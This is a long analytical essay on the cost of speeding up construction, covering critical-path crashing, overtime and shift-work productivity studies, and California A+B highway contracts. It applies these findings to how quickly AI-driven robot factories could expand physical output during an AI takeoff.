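# The cost of building fast, and what it means for the speed of AI takeoff

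## Crashing a construction schedule, and why it matters for AI takeoff

Builders can usually finish a factory, a road or a power station sooner if the owner pays more, up to a point. Past that point, spending more doesn't speed up the work, and some rushed projects fail. This trade-off between time and money is an old subject in construction management and has recently come up in discussions of AI. If AI systems and robots can one day build factories that produce more robots, will the cost of building quickly limit how fast industry can grow?

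People who forecast this kind of growth have mostly dealt with the cost of haste in passing. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on how fast robots could multiply, mentions it twice. In estimating that physical capital could double in about a year, it treats the cost as a small factor, because very ambitious factories have gone up in less than a year when people really tried. For robots that double every five months, it expects very large penalties, because a factory that now takes one to two years would have to go up in weeks, about 50 times faster. Both statements may well be right, but neither gives a figure for the cost. The cost must become large somewhere between a modest speedup and a 50-fold one, and we can look for that point in the records of people who have paid to build faster.

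### The critical path

Late in 1956 the chemical company DuPont, which had about 50 construction projects to manage, asked one of its engineers, Morgan Walker, to look into scheduling. Walker took the problem to James Kelley, a mathematician at the computer maker Remington Rand Univac, as *The origins of CPM* (Kelley, Walker and Sayer, 1989) recounts. Kelley and Walker's method became public in March 1959, and that December they described it at a computing conference in Boston in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (Kelley and Walker, 1959).

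The planner lists each job, how long it takes, and which other jobs have to finish first. A job that waits for several others can start only when the last of them finishes. The earliest time of event j is therefore t(j) = max[t(i) + y(i,j)], where t(i) is the starting time of a job leading into j, y(i,j) is that job's duration, and the maximum is taken over all such jobs. Applying this rule from the first job to the last gives the shortest time in which the project can finish. The chain of jobs that sets this time is the critical path, and a one-day delay on it delays the whole project by a day. Other jobs have some float, which is the amount they can run late without moving the finishing date.

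Crashing means shortening a project by spending more on the critical jobs, the ones that set its length. Kelley and Walker gave each job a normal duration, at which it costs least, and a crash duration, the shortest possible at any cost. They assumed that cost rises in a straight line as a job is shortened from one to the other. A computer then worked out the cheapest way to reach each possible finishing date. It shortened whichever critical jobs cost least per day saved, until another chain of jobs became just as long and had to be shortened too. Each further day saved costs more as more jobs become critical, and the process stops when every job on some critical path is at its crash duration.

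Crashing is one form of schedule compression, which means deliberately shortening a planned schedule. Another is fast-tracking, which overlaps activities that would normally follow one another. In construction, this usually means starting to build before the design is finished. GAO's *Strategies for Recovery and Acceleration*, a guide from the US Congress's audit office, lists side effects of both. Crashing costs more and may lower quality if less experienced people do the work. Fast-tracking can stretch crews too thin, and it adds risk because designers may change something a crew has already built, which the crew then has to rebuild.

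So far this covers only direct costs, meaning the labour, equipment and materials that go into particular jobs. A project also has indirect costs, such as supervision and administration, which run for as long as the project does. Kelley and Walker's curve showed only direct cost, which rises as the schedule gets shorter. They told managers to weigh it against overheads, penalties for lateness and lost sales, all of which fall as the schedule gets shorter. Total cost plotted against duration is therefore typically U-shaped, with the cheapest duration somewhere between very slow and very fast. Shortening a project saves money until it reaches that duration and adds to the cost after that. As Mohammadjafari, Ghannadpour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-Objective Multi-mode Time-Cost Tradeoff modeling in Construction Projects Considering Productivity Improvement*, an owner can therefore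 sometimes cut time and cost together.

### A worked example

Suppose building a small factory involves three jobs. The foundations take 8 weeks, or as few as 6 at an extra $10,000 for each week saved. The owner orders the equipment on the day digging starts, and it takes 12 weeks to arrive, or as few as 8 at an extra $30,000 for each week saved. Installation can start once the foundations are finished and the equipment has arrived, and takes 4 weeks, or 3 for an extra $50,000. Overheads cost $40,000 a week until the factory is finished.

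At the normal pace, the project takes 16 weeks because the equipment takes 12 weeks to arrive and 4 to install. The foundations have 4 weeks of float. Each week cut from the delivery time costs the owner $30,000 and saves $40,000 in overheads, a net gain of $10,000. The owner can cut four weeks this way, which shortens the project to 12 weeks. After that, only installation can be shortened, by one week, which costs $50,000 and again saves $40,000. This brings the project to 11 weeks, the shortest possible schedule.

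| Duration | Extra direct cost | Overheads | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 weeks (normal) | $0 | $640,000 | $640,000 |
| 15 weeks | $30,000 | $600,000 | $630,000 |
| 14 weeks | $60,000 | $560,000 | $620,000 |
| 13 weeks | $90,000 | $520,000 | $610,000 |
| 12 weeks (cheapest) | $120,000 | $480,000 | $600,000 |
| 11 weeks (floor) | $170,000 | $440,000 | $610,000 |
| 11 weeks, every job crashed | $190,000 | $440,000 | $630,000 |

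The foundations are by far the cheapest job to speed up, but doing so does not shorten the project. In the 16-week schedule, they would only sit finished for longer. In the 11-week schedule, they take 8 weeks, as does the equipment, which cannot arrive any sooner. An owner who crashes every job therefore spends $20,000 more than necessary to open on the same day.

The table leaves out the normal direct cost, which is the same in every row. If that cost is $1 million, the 11-week schedule raises direct costs by 17%, but the total cost, including overheads, is nearly 2% lower than at 16 weeks. A crash premium (the extra cost of the faster build as a share of the normal cost) therefore means little unless we know which costs it covers and which schedule counts as normal.

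The cheapest duration also depends on how much the owner gains by finishing a week sooner. If overheads were $20,000 a week, none of the purchases in the table would save money, and the owner should take the full 16 weeks. If overheads were the original $40,000 and the finished factory would earn another $20,000 a week, each week of delay would cost $60,000. Even buying the installation week would then save money, so the fastest schedule would be best. Owners do make this calculation. *Optimum Degree of Activity Accelerating and Overlapping in Schedule Compression* describes a company that will accept a higher building cost to start selling sooner, because its product now sells for much more than its feasibility study assumed.

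### How steep is the curve?

On DuPont's projects, finishing somewhat faster than the lowest-cost schedule added surprisingly little cost. The first live test was a $10 million chemical plant, which Kelley and Walker's team broke down into 393 construction jobs. The computer found a schedule two months shorter than the authorised one at no extra cost, and another two months could be cut for 1% more in variable direct cost. Only about a tenth of the jobs were critical, so only those needed speeding up. These savings were calculated but not tested, because DuPont ran the project on its ordinary schedule. Kelley and Walker acknowledged that the first two months might have been padding or error in the original estimate.

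Maintenance shutdowns at DuPont's Louisville works are better evidence, because crews there actually worked to the new schedules. The average shutdown fell from 125 hours to 93, mainly through better analysis of the work. Kelley and Walker expected that expediting the critical jobs and improving labour performance on them would cut it further, to 78 hours. If they were right, about two-thirds of the total saving came from planning. Walker recalled in the 1989 history that before the method existed, managers responded to a likely delay by putting more men on every job, which he called "commonplace and stupid".

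Some of the apparent cost of building fast may come from bad planning. It is hard to tell how much from DuPont alone, because the company started from the scheduling habits of the 1950s, and a builder who already plans well can save less time without spending more.

The early curves may also have been too gentle. In *Non-linear time-cost trade-off models of activity crashing*, Ballesteros-Pérez, Elamrousy and González-Cruz (2019) object to drawing a straight line between normal and crash cost, because crews lose efficiency as more of them work on the same job. They give n crews an efficiency of n^−α, where α is 0 if the crews never get in each other's way and 1 if extra crews add nothing. The job then takes 1/n^(1−α) of its one-crew time, and its labour costs n^α times as much. If α is 0.3, a value chosen only for illustration, two crews need 62% of the time and cost 23% more, while four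 crews need 38% of the time and cost 52% more. The second doubling saves less time and adds more cost than the first. The model also distinguishes crews that help one another finish from crews that each do only their own share. When crews don't help one another, the job lasts until the slowest one finishes. They tested the model only on a fictitious project, so it gives the shape of the curve, but its steepness still has to be measured on real sites.

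### What "fast" can mean

An owner can plan for speed before work starts, for example by deciding that a plant will take nine months instead of eighteen and arranging the design, orders and crews to suit. *Planned Schedule Compression Concept File For Electrical Contractors* lists 29 measures of this kind, in areas such as materials, tools, information and construction methods.

Shortening a schedule midway is different because the contractor has already priced the job and hired for it. Then the owner adds work, or something goes wrong and the owner will not move the deadline. *Schedule Compression Effects on Labor Productivity* (Hanna, 2004) cites earlier research in which more than 90% of electrical contractors had worked under a compressed schedule, and owners refused extra time for delays on about three projects out of four. One of the paper's cases is a football stadium that a tornado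 hit eleven months into construction. The contractor asked for more time, did not get it, sped up the work, and still reached substantial completion 28 days late.

That stadium was accelerated and still finished late, so it helps to distinguish slippage from both kinds of compression. A project slips when it finishes after its planned date, however fast it was built. A plant planned for 10 months that takes 13 is late, but it is still built much faster than one that takes 24 months as planned. Late projects often cost more than their budgets, partly because overheads keep running, but it doesn't follow that the hurry caused the extra cost or that a shorter plan would have been cheaper.

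The Construction Industry Institute's *Concepts and Methods of Schedule Compression* (1988) similarly distinguishes planning time in advance, which it calls proactive, from recovering lost time. An economy that builds thousands of similar factories would mostly plan in advance. So the cost of rescuing a project halfway through probably overstates what such an economy would pay for speed, though it would still have to rescue some projects.

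People discussing the cost of speed also tend to confuse three quantities: the price of saving time, the shortest possible schedule, and the risk that something goes wrong. In the worked example, cutting the last week costs a net $10,000. No sum of money gets the factory open in less than 11 weeks unless the builder changes the method, say by buying equipment that a dealer already has in stock. The 11-week schedule is also risky, because all three jobs are critical and none has any float. If the foundations and the equipment each have an independent 80% chance of being ready on time, installation has only a 64% chance of starting on time. In the 16-week schedule, the foundations could run almost a month late without delaying the opening. Spending $20,000 on faster foundations wouldn't bring that opening forward, but it would add two weeks of protection against a late pour. An average of the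 costs of finished projects includes the price of speed but leaves out the projects that failed because they were rushed.

### Takeoff speed and the industrial explosion

AI takeoff is the transition from AI as a small influence on the world to AI as an overwhelming one. AI Impacts, a research group, has collected definitions of its speed. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Building costs have no bearing on a takeoff of minutes or days, which would have to run on existing computers. They matter a good deal under Christiano's definition, because world output includes physical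 goods, and the plants that make them have to be built. Takeoff speed here mainly means how quickly physical production grows once AI can do most human work.

Forethought calls this kind of rapid growth an industrial explosion, in which robot factories build more and better robot factories, which build more in turn. It sketches three stages: human workers directed by AI, then fully autonomous factories, then machines on a very small scale. The cost of building fast matters most in the middle stage, when the economy is still building recognisable factories, mines and power plants. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, argues from US industrial data that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year, or in well under two years once building delays are included. Today's economy takes decades. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*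 (Binder, 2026) presents the case in plain terms. Economists disagree about whether anything like this will happen. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, while Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, expect weak links to hold growth back.

Building speed would matter much more in such an economy because output would double so quickly. Output that grows at a continuous rate g per year doubles in 0.69/g years, so it doubles every 23 years at 3% growth and about every ten months at a rate of 0.8. Consider a factory that equals 1% of the country's industrial capacity when construction starts and takes two years to open. In the economy growing at 3%, it opens as about 0.94% of capacity. In the economy growing at a rate of 0.8, it opens as 0.2%, because total capacity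 has doubled more than twice in the meantime. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, Binder makes the same comparison in terms of capital. At an interest rate of 5%, a two-year construction lag, the wait between committing resources to a plant and getting output from it, adds about 10% to the cost of capital. At a growth rate of 0.8, the same wait forgoes more than a doubling of output.

Builders spend money throughout construction, so the average delay between spending a dollar and finishing the factory is shorter than the construction time. If spending is spread evenly, the delay is about half the construction time. Cutting a build from eighteen months to six therefore shortens the average delay by six months. In six months, an economy that doubles every year grows 41%, while one that grows 3% a year grows about 1.5%. Judged on growth alone, a 20% premium for crashing the schedule would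 be worth paying in the fast economy but not in the slow one. The premium still does harm in the fast economy, because the same resources build fewer factories, but it does less harm than waiting.

DuPont was in this position at Louisville. Idle hours there cost so much in lost production that the planners ignored the cost of labour and looked for the shortest possible shutdown. Fast growth raises the value of each week, which moves the cheapest schedule left on the U-shaped curve, towards the time floor. Once a builder reaches the floor, a bigger budget no longer helps, and the build time depends on how long the quickest method takes and how often it fails.

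A single project's cost curve does not show what happens when many projects compete for the same resources. A builder who crashes one factory can hire cranes and crews away from other sites, but an economy that crashes all its factories together has no other sites to hire from. It has to make the extra cranes and robots first, using output that it also wants to turn into factories. Kelley and Walker found that schedules for a single project were usually easy to carry out, but that sharing men and equipment among several at once was a very difficult problem, which they had not solved. Even a single project could run short of workers. In one case the schedule called for 27 mechanics when only 8 were available, and spreading out the work lengthened the critical path by about 20%.

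## Overtime, crowded sites and night shifts

A contractor who needs more done each week can have the present crew work longer hours, bring in more workers, or send in a second crew when the first goes home. All three usually get more work done per week, at least for a while, but less per hour of labor. The contractor still pays for the less productive hours, so lost output per hour is a large part of the extra cost of building fast on an ordinary site.

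### Why output per hour falls

Overtime is the easiest to arrange because the crew already knows the job. But tired workers slow down, make more mistakes and miss more days. Awad Hanna, a professor of construction engineering at the University of Wisconsin, adds that some crew members slow down on purpose to earn more overtime pay.

The slowdown affects the whole week, including the 40 hours the crew would have worked anyway. If a crew works H hours and loses a share L of its hourly output, it does the work of H × (1 − L) normal hours. Overtime therefore adds nothing once L reaches 1 − 40/H, which is 20% for a 50-hour week and 33% for a 60-hour week. A 10% loss in a 50-hour week cancels half of the ten extra hours.

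Adding workers avoids the fatigue but crowds the site. Mader's *Schedule Compression Can Hurt Productivity on Job* cites Hanna's rule of thumb that each worker needs 200 square feet. With less room, workers get in each other's way and wait for one another. The same foremen have to supervise more workers, tools run short, and engineers take longer to answer questions. New workers don't reach the expected speed until their second or third week, and existing workers lose time showing them what to do. The exponent α in Ballesteros-Pérez and colleagues' crew formula above represents losses of this kind.

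A second shift avoids both problems, but the two crews have to hand work over to each other. The night crew may find the supply stores closed and nobody in the office who can make a decision. Night workers sleep about half an hour less than day workers, and the studies that Hanna cites disagree on whether the body takes one to two weeks or about four to adjust. Poor lighting adds to the risk of accidents. Contractors who run night shifts well give the second crew separate tasks and have the foremen overlap by an hour or two. This takes more managers, who can be hard to find. One contractor that had planned a job for 80 workers ended up with as many as 750 and could not find enough managers to split them into two shifts.

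### What Hanna measured

Hanna's 2004 study covers sheet metal contractors, who mostly install ducts for heating and ventilation. His team sent questionnaires to contractors across the United States and collected project records over 18 months. For each project, they took the hours actually worked, subtracted the estimated hours (including approved changes), and divided the difference by the hours worked. They then fitted this loss to the amount of overtime, crowding or shift work on the project. Hanna's fitted values include these:

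| Method | Amount used | Change in output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Overtime | 10% of estimated hours | −10% |
| Overtime | 30% of estimated hours | −17% |
| Overtime | 50% of estimated hours | −24% |
| More workers, peak crew of 10 | Peak twice the average | −9% |
| More workers, peak crew of 10 | Peak three times the average | −21% |
| More workers, peak crew of 50 | Peak twice the average | −20% |
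| More workers, peak crew of 50 | Peak three times the average | −32% |
| Second shift | 2% of budgeted hours | +8% |
| Second shift | 10% of budgeted hours | −3% |
| Second shift | 50% of budgeted hours | −14% |

Overtime of 50% means 60-hour weeks from start to finish. The overtime figures lie on a straight line, while the shift figures fall quickly at first and then flatten out. The break-even point is at about 6% of budgeted hours.

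Hanna, Chang and colleagues (2008) got a similar result in *Impact of shift work on labor productivity for labor intensive contractor*. They estimate that shift work affects productivity by anywhere from an 11% gain to a 17% loss, depending on how much of it the contractor uses. They conclude that small amounts of well-organised shift work are a very effective way to speed up a job. Researchers have since used Hanna's values to estimate the cost of building emergency food factories around the clock.

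Output per hour also fell in other trades as the working week or the project got longer, according to Hanna, Taylor and Sullivan's *Impact of Extended Overtime on Construction Labor Productivity* (2005), which used questionnaires on 88 projects, mostly electrical and mechanical work. *Quantifying the Impact of Schedule Compression on Labor Productivity* (2007) presents a broader model based on 66 mechanical and 37 sheet metal projects. Contractors can use the model during a project to manage the factors that lower output, and afterward to avoid lawsuits.

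The crowding figures are the hardest to trust. Hanna counts a project as overmanned if its peak crew is more than 1.6 times its average crew. But in the same study's benchmark for normal sheet metal projects, built from more than 400 data points, the peak is about 1.8 times the average. A normal project with 50 workers at its peak would therefore lose 18% of its output to overmanning. Some of that loss must come from something else, or the contractor's estimate must already allow for it.

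### The overtime charts and their critics

Contractors and owners have argued for decades over who should pay for the hours lost to overtime. One of the charts they cite most comes from *Scheduled Overtime Effect on Construction Projects* (1980), published by the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives whose companies buy a lot of construction. In the chart, hourly output in a 50-hour week is 93% of normal for the first two weeks and drops to 75% after about ten. In a 60-hour week it starts at 90% and drops to 66%, at which point the crew does slightly less in 60 hours than a rested crew does in 40.

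In the Roundtable's chart, a worker on 60-hour weeks gains about 72 normal hours over a 40-hour schedule in the first eight weeks, or nearly two weeks of progress, and then loses only 0.4 hours a week. At that rate, the crew would need more than three years to fall behind. Oddly, the 50-hour schedule falls behind sooner, after about 20 weeks. The chart therefore doesn't support the Roundtable's conclusion that a project on 60-hour weeks for more than about two months will finish later than if the same crew had worked 40 hours all along.

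The engineer H. Randolph Thomas reviewed the literature behind such charts in *Effects of Scheduled Overtime on Labor Productivity* (1992). He found very little original data, all of it from the late 1960s or earlier, and many studies simply quoted one another. The studies broadly agreed that overtime lowers efficiency, but many showed almost no effect from the number of hours per day or days per week, which he called "strange and largely unbelievable".

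Braimah, Ndekugri and Gameson (2006), in *A review of industry standards and publications/charts for adjusting productivity losses*, traced where the numbers came from. The Roundtable's data came from a series of short jobs on one project in the 1960s, and outsiders don't know which trades did the work. The American Association of Cost Engineers reused the same data for its own chart. The mechanical contractors' association based its guidelines on a 1947 government study of factories, and the electrical contractors' association asked 289 of its members for their views. Braimah and colleagues also note that contractors' associations have an interest in making these losses look large, since their members use the charts to claim money from owners.

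The mechanical contractors have since conceded part of this. *How to Estimate the Impacts of Overtime on Labor Productivity* (Koontz, 2020) told members that their association had no empirical overtime study of its own. The 2020 edition of its manual combines three outside studies, by the Roundtable, Thomas and the electrical contractors. It drops a US Army Corps of Engineers chart that the 2018 edition still used, although the Army had withdrawn the chart in 1996. Koontz maintains that nobody has proved the data in the three studies inaccurate. In his example, 15 workers on 60-hour weeks lose 333 of their 2,700 hours over three weeks, or about 12%.

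Thomas's own measurements are better than most of what he reviewed. In *Scheduled Overtime and Labor Productivity*, Thomas and Raynar (1997) followed four industrial projects for a total of 121 weeks and found productivity losses of 10–15% in 50- and 60-hour weeks. They took this as support for the Roundtable's curve. The losses match the curve for roughly the first month, but they are less than half of the 34% it eventually reaches for a 60-hour week. The 10–15% range is a better starting point because it was measured on these projects.

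### Zarenski's six months

*Construction Overtime* (Zarenski, 2018) estimates that overtime could shorten a 30-month project by six months and add 15% to its total cost.

In *Overtime Isn't Always What It Seems*, Zarenski (2016) starts with a job that has 4,000 hours of work left, or 100 worker-weeks at 40 hours a week. The crew then moves to six ten-hour days. Zarenski takes his loss rates from a 1985 estimating textbook, which puts the productivity loss on this schedule at 17%, so 60 hours of work yield about 50 productive hours. The job now takes 80 worker-weeks, a saving of 20%, which would be six months on a 30-month job.

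Each week, the worker gets normal pay for 40 hours and time and a half for 20, or 70 hours' pay in total. Over 80 weeks, that adds up to 5,600 hours' pay instead of 4,000, an increase of 40%. If labour makes up 35% of the project's cost, the total cost rises by 0.40 × 0.35 = 14%, which Zarenski gives as 15%. Half of the increase comes from lower output per hour, because the worker has to work 4,800 hours instead of 4,000. The other half is the overtime premium.

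The result depends heavily on the loss rate. The table keeps Zarenski's other assumptions and changes only that one.

| Loss in a 60-hour week | Duration | Labour cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 months | +17% | +6% |
| 10%, the low end of Thomas and Raynar | 22 months | +30% | +10% |
| 15%, their high end | 24 months | +37% | +13% |
| 17%, as in Zarenski | 24 months | +40% | +14% |
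| 24%, from Hanna's sheet metal projects | 26 months | +53% | +19% |
| Rising to 34%, as on the Business Roundtable chart | 30 months | +74% | +26% |

The Roundtable's figures imply that the owner would pay a quarter more and save no time, whereas Thomas and Raynar's imply that paying a premium of 10–13% to speed up the work would save six to eight months.

Several of Zarenski's assumptions favour overtime. He applies one loss rate to two years of continuous overtime, but on the Roundtable's chart the loss keeps growing for the first nine or ten weeks. He also shortens the whole schedule in proportion to the labour, although some jobs have to wait for concrete to cure or a transformer to arrive. He assumes time and a half for the sixth day, but notes elsewhere that extra days can cost double. With double pay on Saturdays, labour costs 50% more and the total rises by 17.5%. However, he leaves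 out the overheads saved by finishing early. If overheads make up a tenth of the normal cost, finishing six months sooner saves 2% of the total.

Zarenski suggests that a second shift might be better than longer hours, if the contractor can find enough workers. Suppose two equal crews each work 40 hours a week and lose 17% of their output, the worst figure in Hanna and colleagues' range. Together they do 66 normal hours of work a week, compared with 40 for a single crew. The 30-month job would take 18 months and need 20% more labour hours, which adds 7% to the total cost before shift premiums, lighting and extra supervisors. The second shift saves a year for about half the added cost of saving six months through overtime. This again assumes that labour sets the length of the whole project, and that materials can arrive two-thirds faster.

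### Injuries, defects and rework

Building faster can also lead to more accidents and worse work, but these effects are much less well measured than lost hours. The Roundtable reports that injuries rose with longer hours, both in number and as a rate per hour worked. It relies on US Department of Labor studies from the 1940s. The main study covered 2,445 men and 1,060 women in manufacturing, according to Braimah and colleagues.

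Much of the evidence from building sites is opinion. In the Construction Industry Institute's *Effectiveness of Innovative Crew Scheduling* (2003), unions and contractors agreed that five eight-hour days is the only schedule good for safety. Workers surveyed for a Malaysian thesis, *Extended overtime and the effect to labour productivity in construction*, linked long overtime to more accidents. People who work on sites may well be right, but we can't estimate from their answers how many more injuries to expect from a 60-hour week.

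Park, Kim and colleagues (2010), in *Scheduling Decisions and their Dynamic Consequences on Construction Performance*, surveyed 102 managers, engineers and supervisors on 38 sites in Singapore. More than 80% of those who answered a question about schedule pressure described it as high or very high on their project. Respondents also rated possible effects of haste from 1 (no effect) to 5 (very high). Tiredness from overtime averaged 3.87, and schedule pressure averaged 3.89 for causing defects and 3.72 for causing work out of sequence. All three averages were significantly above the test value of 3.5.

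The test doesn't support Park and colleagues' claim that the survey confirmed several other effects, such as lower quality from overtime (3.19), crowding from extra workers (2.78) and cutting corners under pressure (2.81). The average ratings differ significantly from the threshold of 3.5, but they are below it. Moderate pressure scored 3.79 for raising productivity.

Defects cause delays as well as added expense, because someone has to find and redo the bad work. Cooper (1994), in *The $2,000 hour*, argued that managers who respond to a delay with overtime, pressure and rapid hiring may make the project even later. The same concern motivates the model in *Effects of overtime work and additional resources on project cost and quality* (2000). The best site measurements come from Thomas and Raynar, who counted disruptions, including rework, per 100 work hours. Disruptions became more frequent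 as crews worked more days per week. But the Construction Industry Institute's *Effects of Scheduled Overtime on Labor Productivity* (1994) reports that the most consistent increase was in shortages of materials, tools and the like, and identifies these shortages as the root cause of the lost efficiency.

### Do crews lose output because they hurry?

Contractors often hurry because a project is already in trouble, and that trouble also lowers output. Park and colleagues define high schedule pressure partly as being behind schedule. If respondents under high pressure see more defects, the defects may have caused the pressure.

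Hanna's method has the same problem, because hours over the estimate can also come from a low bid or poor management. He acknowledges this and tries to separate the part due to overtime. On one project in Minnesota, delays by the general contractor pushed the sheet metal crew into overtime, and the job took 8,811 hours instead of 7,340. Hanna's equation gives a loss of 13.1% for that amount of overtime. He applies it to the 5,892 hours worked in the overtime weeks and attributes 772 of the 1,471 extra hours to overtime.

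But Hanna's fitted line starts at a loss of about 7% with no overtime. His projects all had at least 5% overtime, so we can't be sure what happens below that. If the 7% reflects other problems on compressed projects, the overtime in Minnesota explains only about 370 hours of the loss, roughly a quarter instead of half.

A later Wisconsin study had similar findings. *Factors Affecting Construction Labor Productivity* (2018) compares 167 mechanical and electrical projects according to whether each factor was present. Overtime was associated with a 7% loss of productivity, and slow processing of change orders with a loss of nearly 18%. The study does not present these as exact values for each cause. A project with many unanswered change orders is also likely to need overtime, so even the 7% may include some productivity lost because of the changes.

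The apparent gain from a small night shift could come from selection in the other direction. A contractor who sends a few people in at night for a well-defined task has probably planned the job carefully. So we can't conclude that any project can raise its output by 8% by adding a few night workers.

Comparing good and bad periods on the same project removes some of this bias, because the contractor and the original estimate stay the same. The electrical contractors' study that Koontz relies on makes this comparison. ELECTRI, the foundation behind it, presents the study as an answer to older ones with unknown data sources. *Overtime and Productivity in Electrical Construction* (2009) uses the same method and also finds that output per hour falls as weekly hours rise. Some bias remains, because electricians do much of their work near the end of a project, when other trades' delays have accumulated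 and overtime starts.

Contractors often schedule overtime to attract workers. The Roundtable reports a survey of large US contractors in the late 1960s in which 66% of overtime schedules existed for this reason, and only 34% to keep up or speed up the work. Projects that use overtime to attract workers avoid the bias from rescuing late jobs, but they have another bias, because a contractor who struggles to attract workers may have to hire less skilled ones. The Roundtable also describes a seven-week shutdown job on 70-hour weeks where managers closed the site for one Sunday. Measured output rose from 86% of the standard to 99% the following week. The rise looks like an effect of rest, though it comes from one week on one job.

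Overtime probably lowers productivity, but a loss of 10–15% in a 50- or 60-hour week is easier to defend than the larger figures. Some of that loss may have little to do with fatigue. Thomas and Raynar blamed the difficulty of supplying materials, tools, equipment and information at the faster rate. A contractor who has ordered pipe for a 40-hour week will run short at 60 hours, however rested the crew is. An owner who plans for the faster pace from the start can order enough pipe. Robots that never got tired would also need it delivered on time.

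## Highway contracts that pay for early completion

On ordinary projects, contractors often hurry because the job is already in trouble, so comparing rushed projects with unrushed ones doesn't isolate the cost of speed. Some highway departments, however, choose which jobs to speed up before work starts, mostly based on size and traffic. They put a dollar value on each day, and contractors commit to a number of days in response. We can use those commitments to estimate the cost of speed.

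### How A+B bidding works

In an ordinary road auction, the highway department sets the deadline and the lowest price wins. In A+B bidding, each contractor bids a price (the A part) and a number of working days. The department calculates the B part by multiplying the days by the user cost, which is roughly the value of the time drivers lose to the roadworks each day. The lowest sum of A and B wins.

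Suppose the department's engineer allows 200 days for a job and the user cost is $15,000 a day.

| | Price (A) | Days | Days × $15,000 (B) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower contractor | $20.0 million | 200 | $3.0 million | $23.0 million |
| Faster contractor | $20.8 million | 130 | $1.95 million | $22.75 million |

The faster contractor wins despite its higher price. The department pays it $20.8 million, because the B part is used only to rank the bids. The department therefore spends an extra $800,000 to have the road finished 70 working days sooner, or about $11,400 per day saved.

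The faster contractor had a reason to stop at 130 days. Each day it cuts lets it raise its price by $15,000 without changing its sum, so it keeps cutting until the next day would cost about $15,000 to save. Its bid therefore shows roughly what the last day cost to save.

This only works if the penalty for finishing late is at least as high as the user cost. Otherwise contractors gain by promising dates they don't intend to meet. *Procurement Contracting with Time Incentives* (Bajari and Lewis, 2009) reports that California's transport department, Caltrans, set the penalty too low in some of its first A+B contracts, and contractors bid a completion time of one day.

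### The California contracts

Bajari and Lewis collected data on road contracts Caltrans awarded between 2003 and 2008. The five districts that regularly used A+B awarded 79 such contracts and 603 ordinary ones. The A+B jobs were about four times as large on average, so a simple comparison would be misleading. But the districts followed fairly clear rules when they chose which jobs would use A+B. The San Francisco Bay Area used it when the engineer expected a job to take more than 100 days. The other districts used it when a job would cost more than $5 million and cause drivers delays valued at more than $5,000 a day. Officials could make exceptions, for instance when a utility company might hold up the work.

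Bajari and Lewis therefore compared 66 A+B contracts with 95 ordinary contracts that were also large enough to qualify. They used a regression to adjust for the engineer's estimates of cost and duration, traffic, lane closures, district, year and type of work. They then paired each A+B contract with the most similar ordinary one. Two-thirds of the pairs shared a district, year and type of work.

The winning A+B contractors committed to about 60% of the days the engineer had allowed, and nearly all of them finished on time. The incentive caused only part of that 40% reduction, because the engineers' schedules were a little loose. On a smaller set of finished jobs, contractors with ordinary contracts used an average of 178 of their 194 allotted days. If A+B contractors would also have beaten the schedule by 8% without the incentive, it cut working time by about 35%. Lewis and Bajari (2011)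 published the study under the same title and gave the speedup as 30–40%.

Winning bids were 7–11% ($1.2–1.8 million per job) higher than they would have been on ordinary contracts. The paired comparison gave an increase of $1.6–2.1 million, with a much wider margin of error. Drivers gained about $7 million per job. That figure assumes roadworks slow traffic from 55 to 35 miles per hour over at most five miles, an assumption Bajari and Lewis consider conservative.

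A+B contracts did not clearly reduce quality. Caltrans deducts money from contractors who finish late or fail to meet specifications. Its deductions averaged $35,000 on 40 finished A+B jobs, compared with less than $5,000 on 47 ordinary ones. The difference is not statistically significant after adjusting for size and other features, and $35,000 is only about 0.2% of the price. However, deductions wouldn't reveal a road that wears out early.

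### What the speed cost contractors

A contractor's bid includes its markup, which can rise or fall under A+B depending on how many rivals can also build quickly. So the 7–11% is what the state pays for speed, and the contractor's own cost of building faster could be quite different.

To estimate the cost, Bajari and Lewis compared how many days contractors offered to save on similar jobs with different user costs. If contractors cut days until saving another would cost them as much as the user cost, their offers show how much each additional day costs to save. User costs differed partly because district offices calculated them differently. The Bay Area district used the usual formula for late penalties, while most others used estimates of traffic delay. On similar jobs, the Bay Area's user costs were about half those of other districts.

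The California contracts are better evidence than a correlation between speed and cost across finished projects, because the contractors chose their speed before anything had gone wrong, and their reward for speed depended partly on which district wrote the contract. The method could still give the wrong answer if districts set high user costs on jobs that were also unusually hard to speed up. Bajari and Lewis think this is unlikely but can't rule it out.

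They assume that the cost of saving one more day is proportional to x^α, where x is the number of days already saved. Their data imply that a 1% higher user cost leads contractors to save about 0.35% more days, so α is 1/0.35, or about 2.9. The total cost of the days saved is then (user cost × days saved)/(1 + α), which means the average day costs about a quarter as much as the last one. The average user cost was about $15,000 and the winners saved about 126 days, so the total is roughly $480,000. Their own contract-by-contract estimate is $474,000.

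That is about 2% of the average A+B contract, which the state's engineers estimated at $22 million. The 95% confidence interval runs from $45,000 to $834,000, or 0.2% to 3.7%. We can also set an upper limit without assuming any particular curve. A contractor that saved 126 days could instead have offered the engineer's full schedule and cut its price by 126 times the daily user cost, without changing its A+B total. It would have done so if the speedup cost more than that price cut, so the speedup cost at most about $1.9 million, or 8% of the contract.

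So the state paid about $1.5 million more per job for speed that probably cost the contractor about $0.5 million. Bajari and Lewis suggest two reasons for the gap. Firms that could build cheaply could often build quickly too, so they faced less competition on A+B jobs, and contractors may have charged for the risk of large penalties. The contractor's cost matters more for economic growth, because the markup moves money from the state to the contractor without using up any steel, cranes or labour.

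The cost rises steeply with speed. Contractors can save the first days by cutting spare time out of the schedule, but after that they have to work at an inefficient scale. Under the formula, saving twice as many days costs about 15 times as much. The table applies the formula to an average A+B contract.

| Working time cut by | Speed | Cost of the last day saved | Total extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
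| 20% | 1.25 times normal | $2,000 | 0.1% |
| 40% (the average bid) | 1.7 times | $15,000 | 2% |
| 60% | 2.5 times | $48,000 | 10% |
| 80% | 5 times | $110,000 | 31% |

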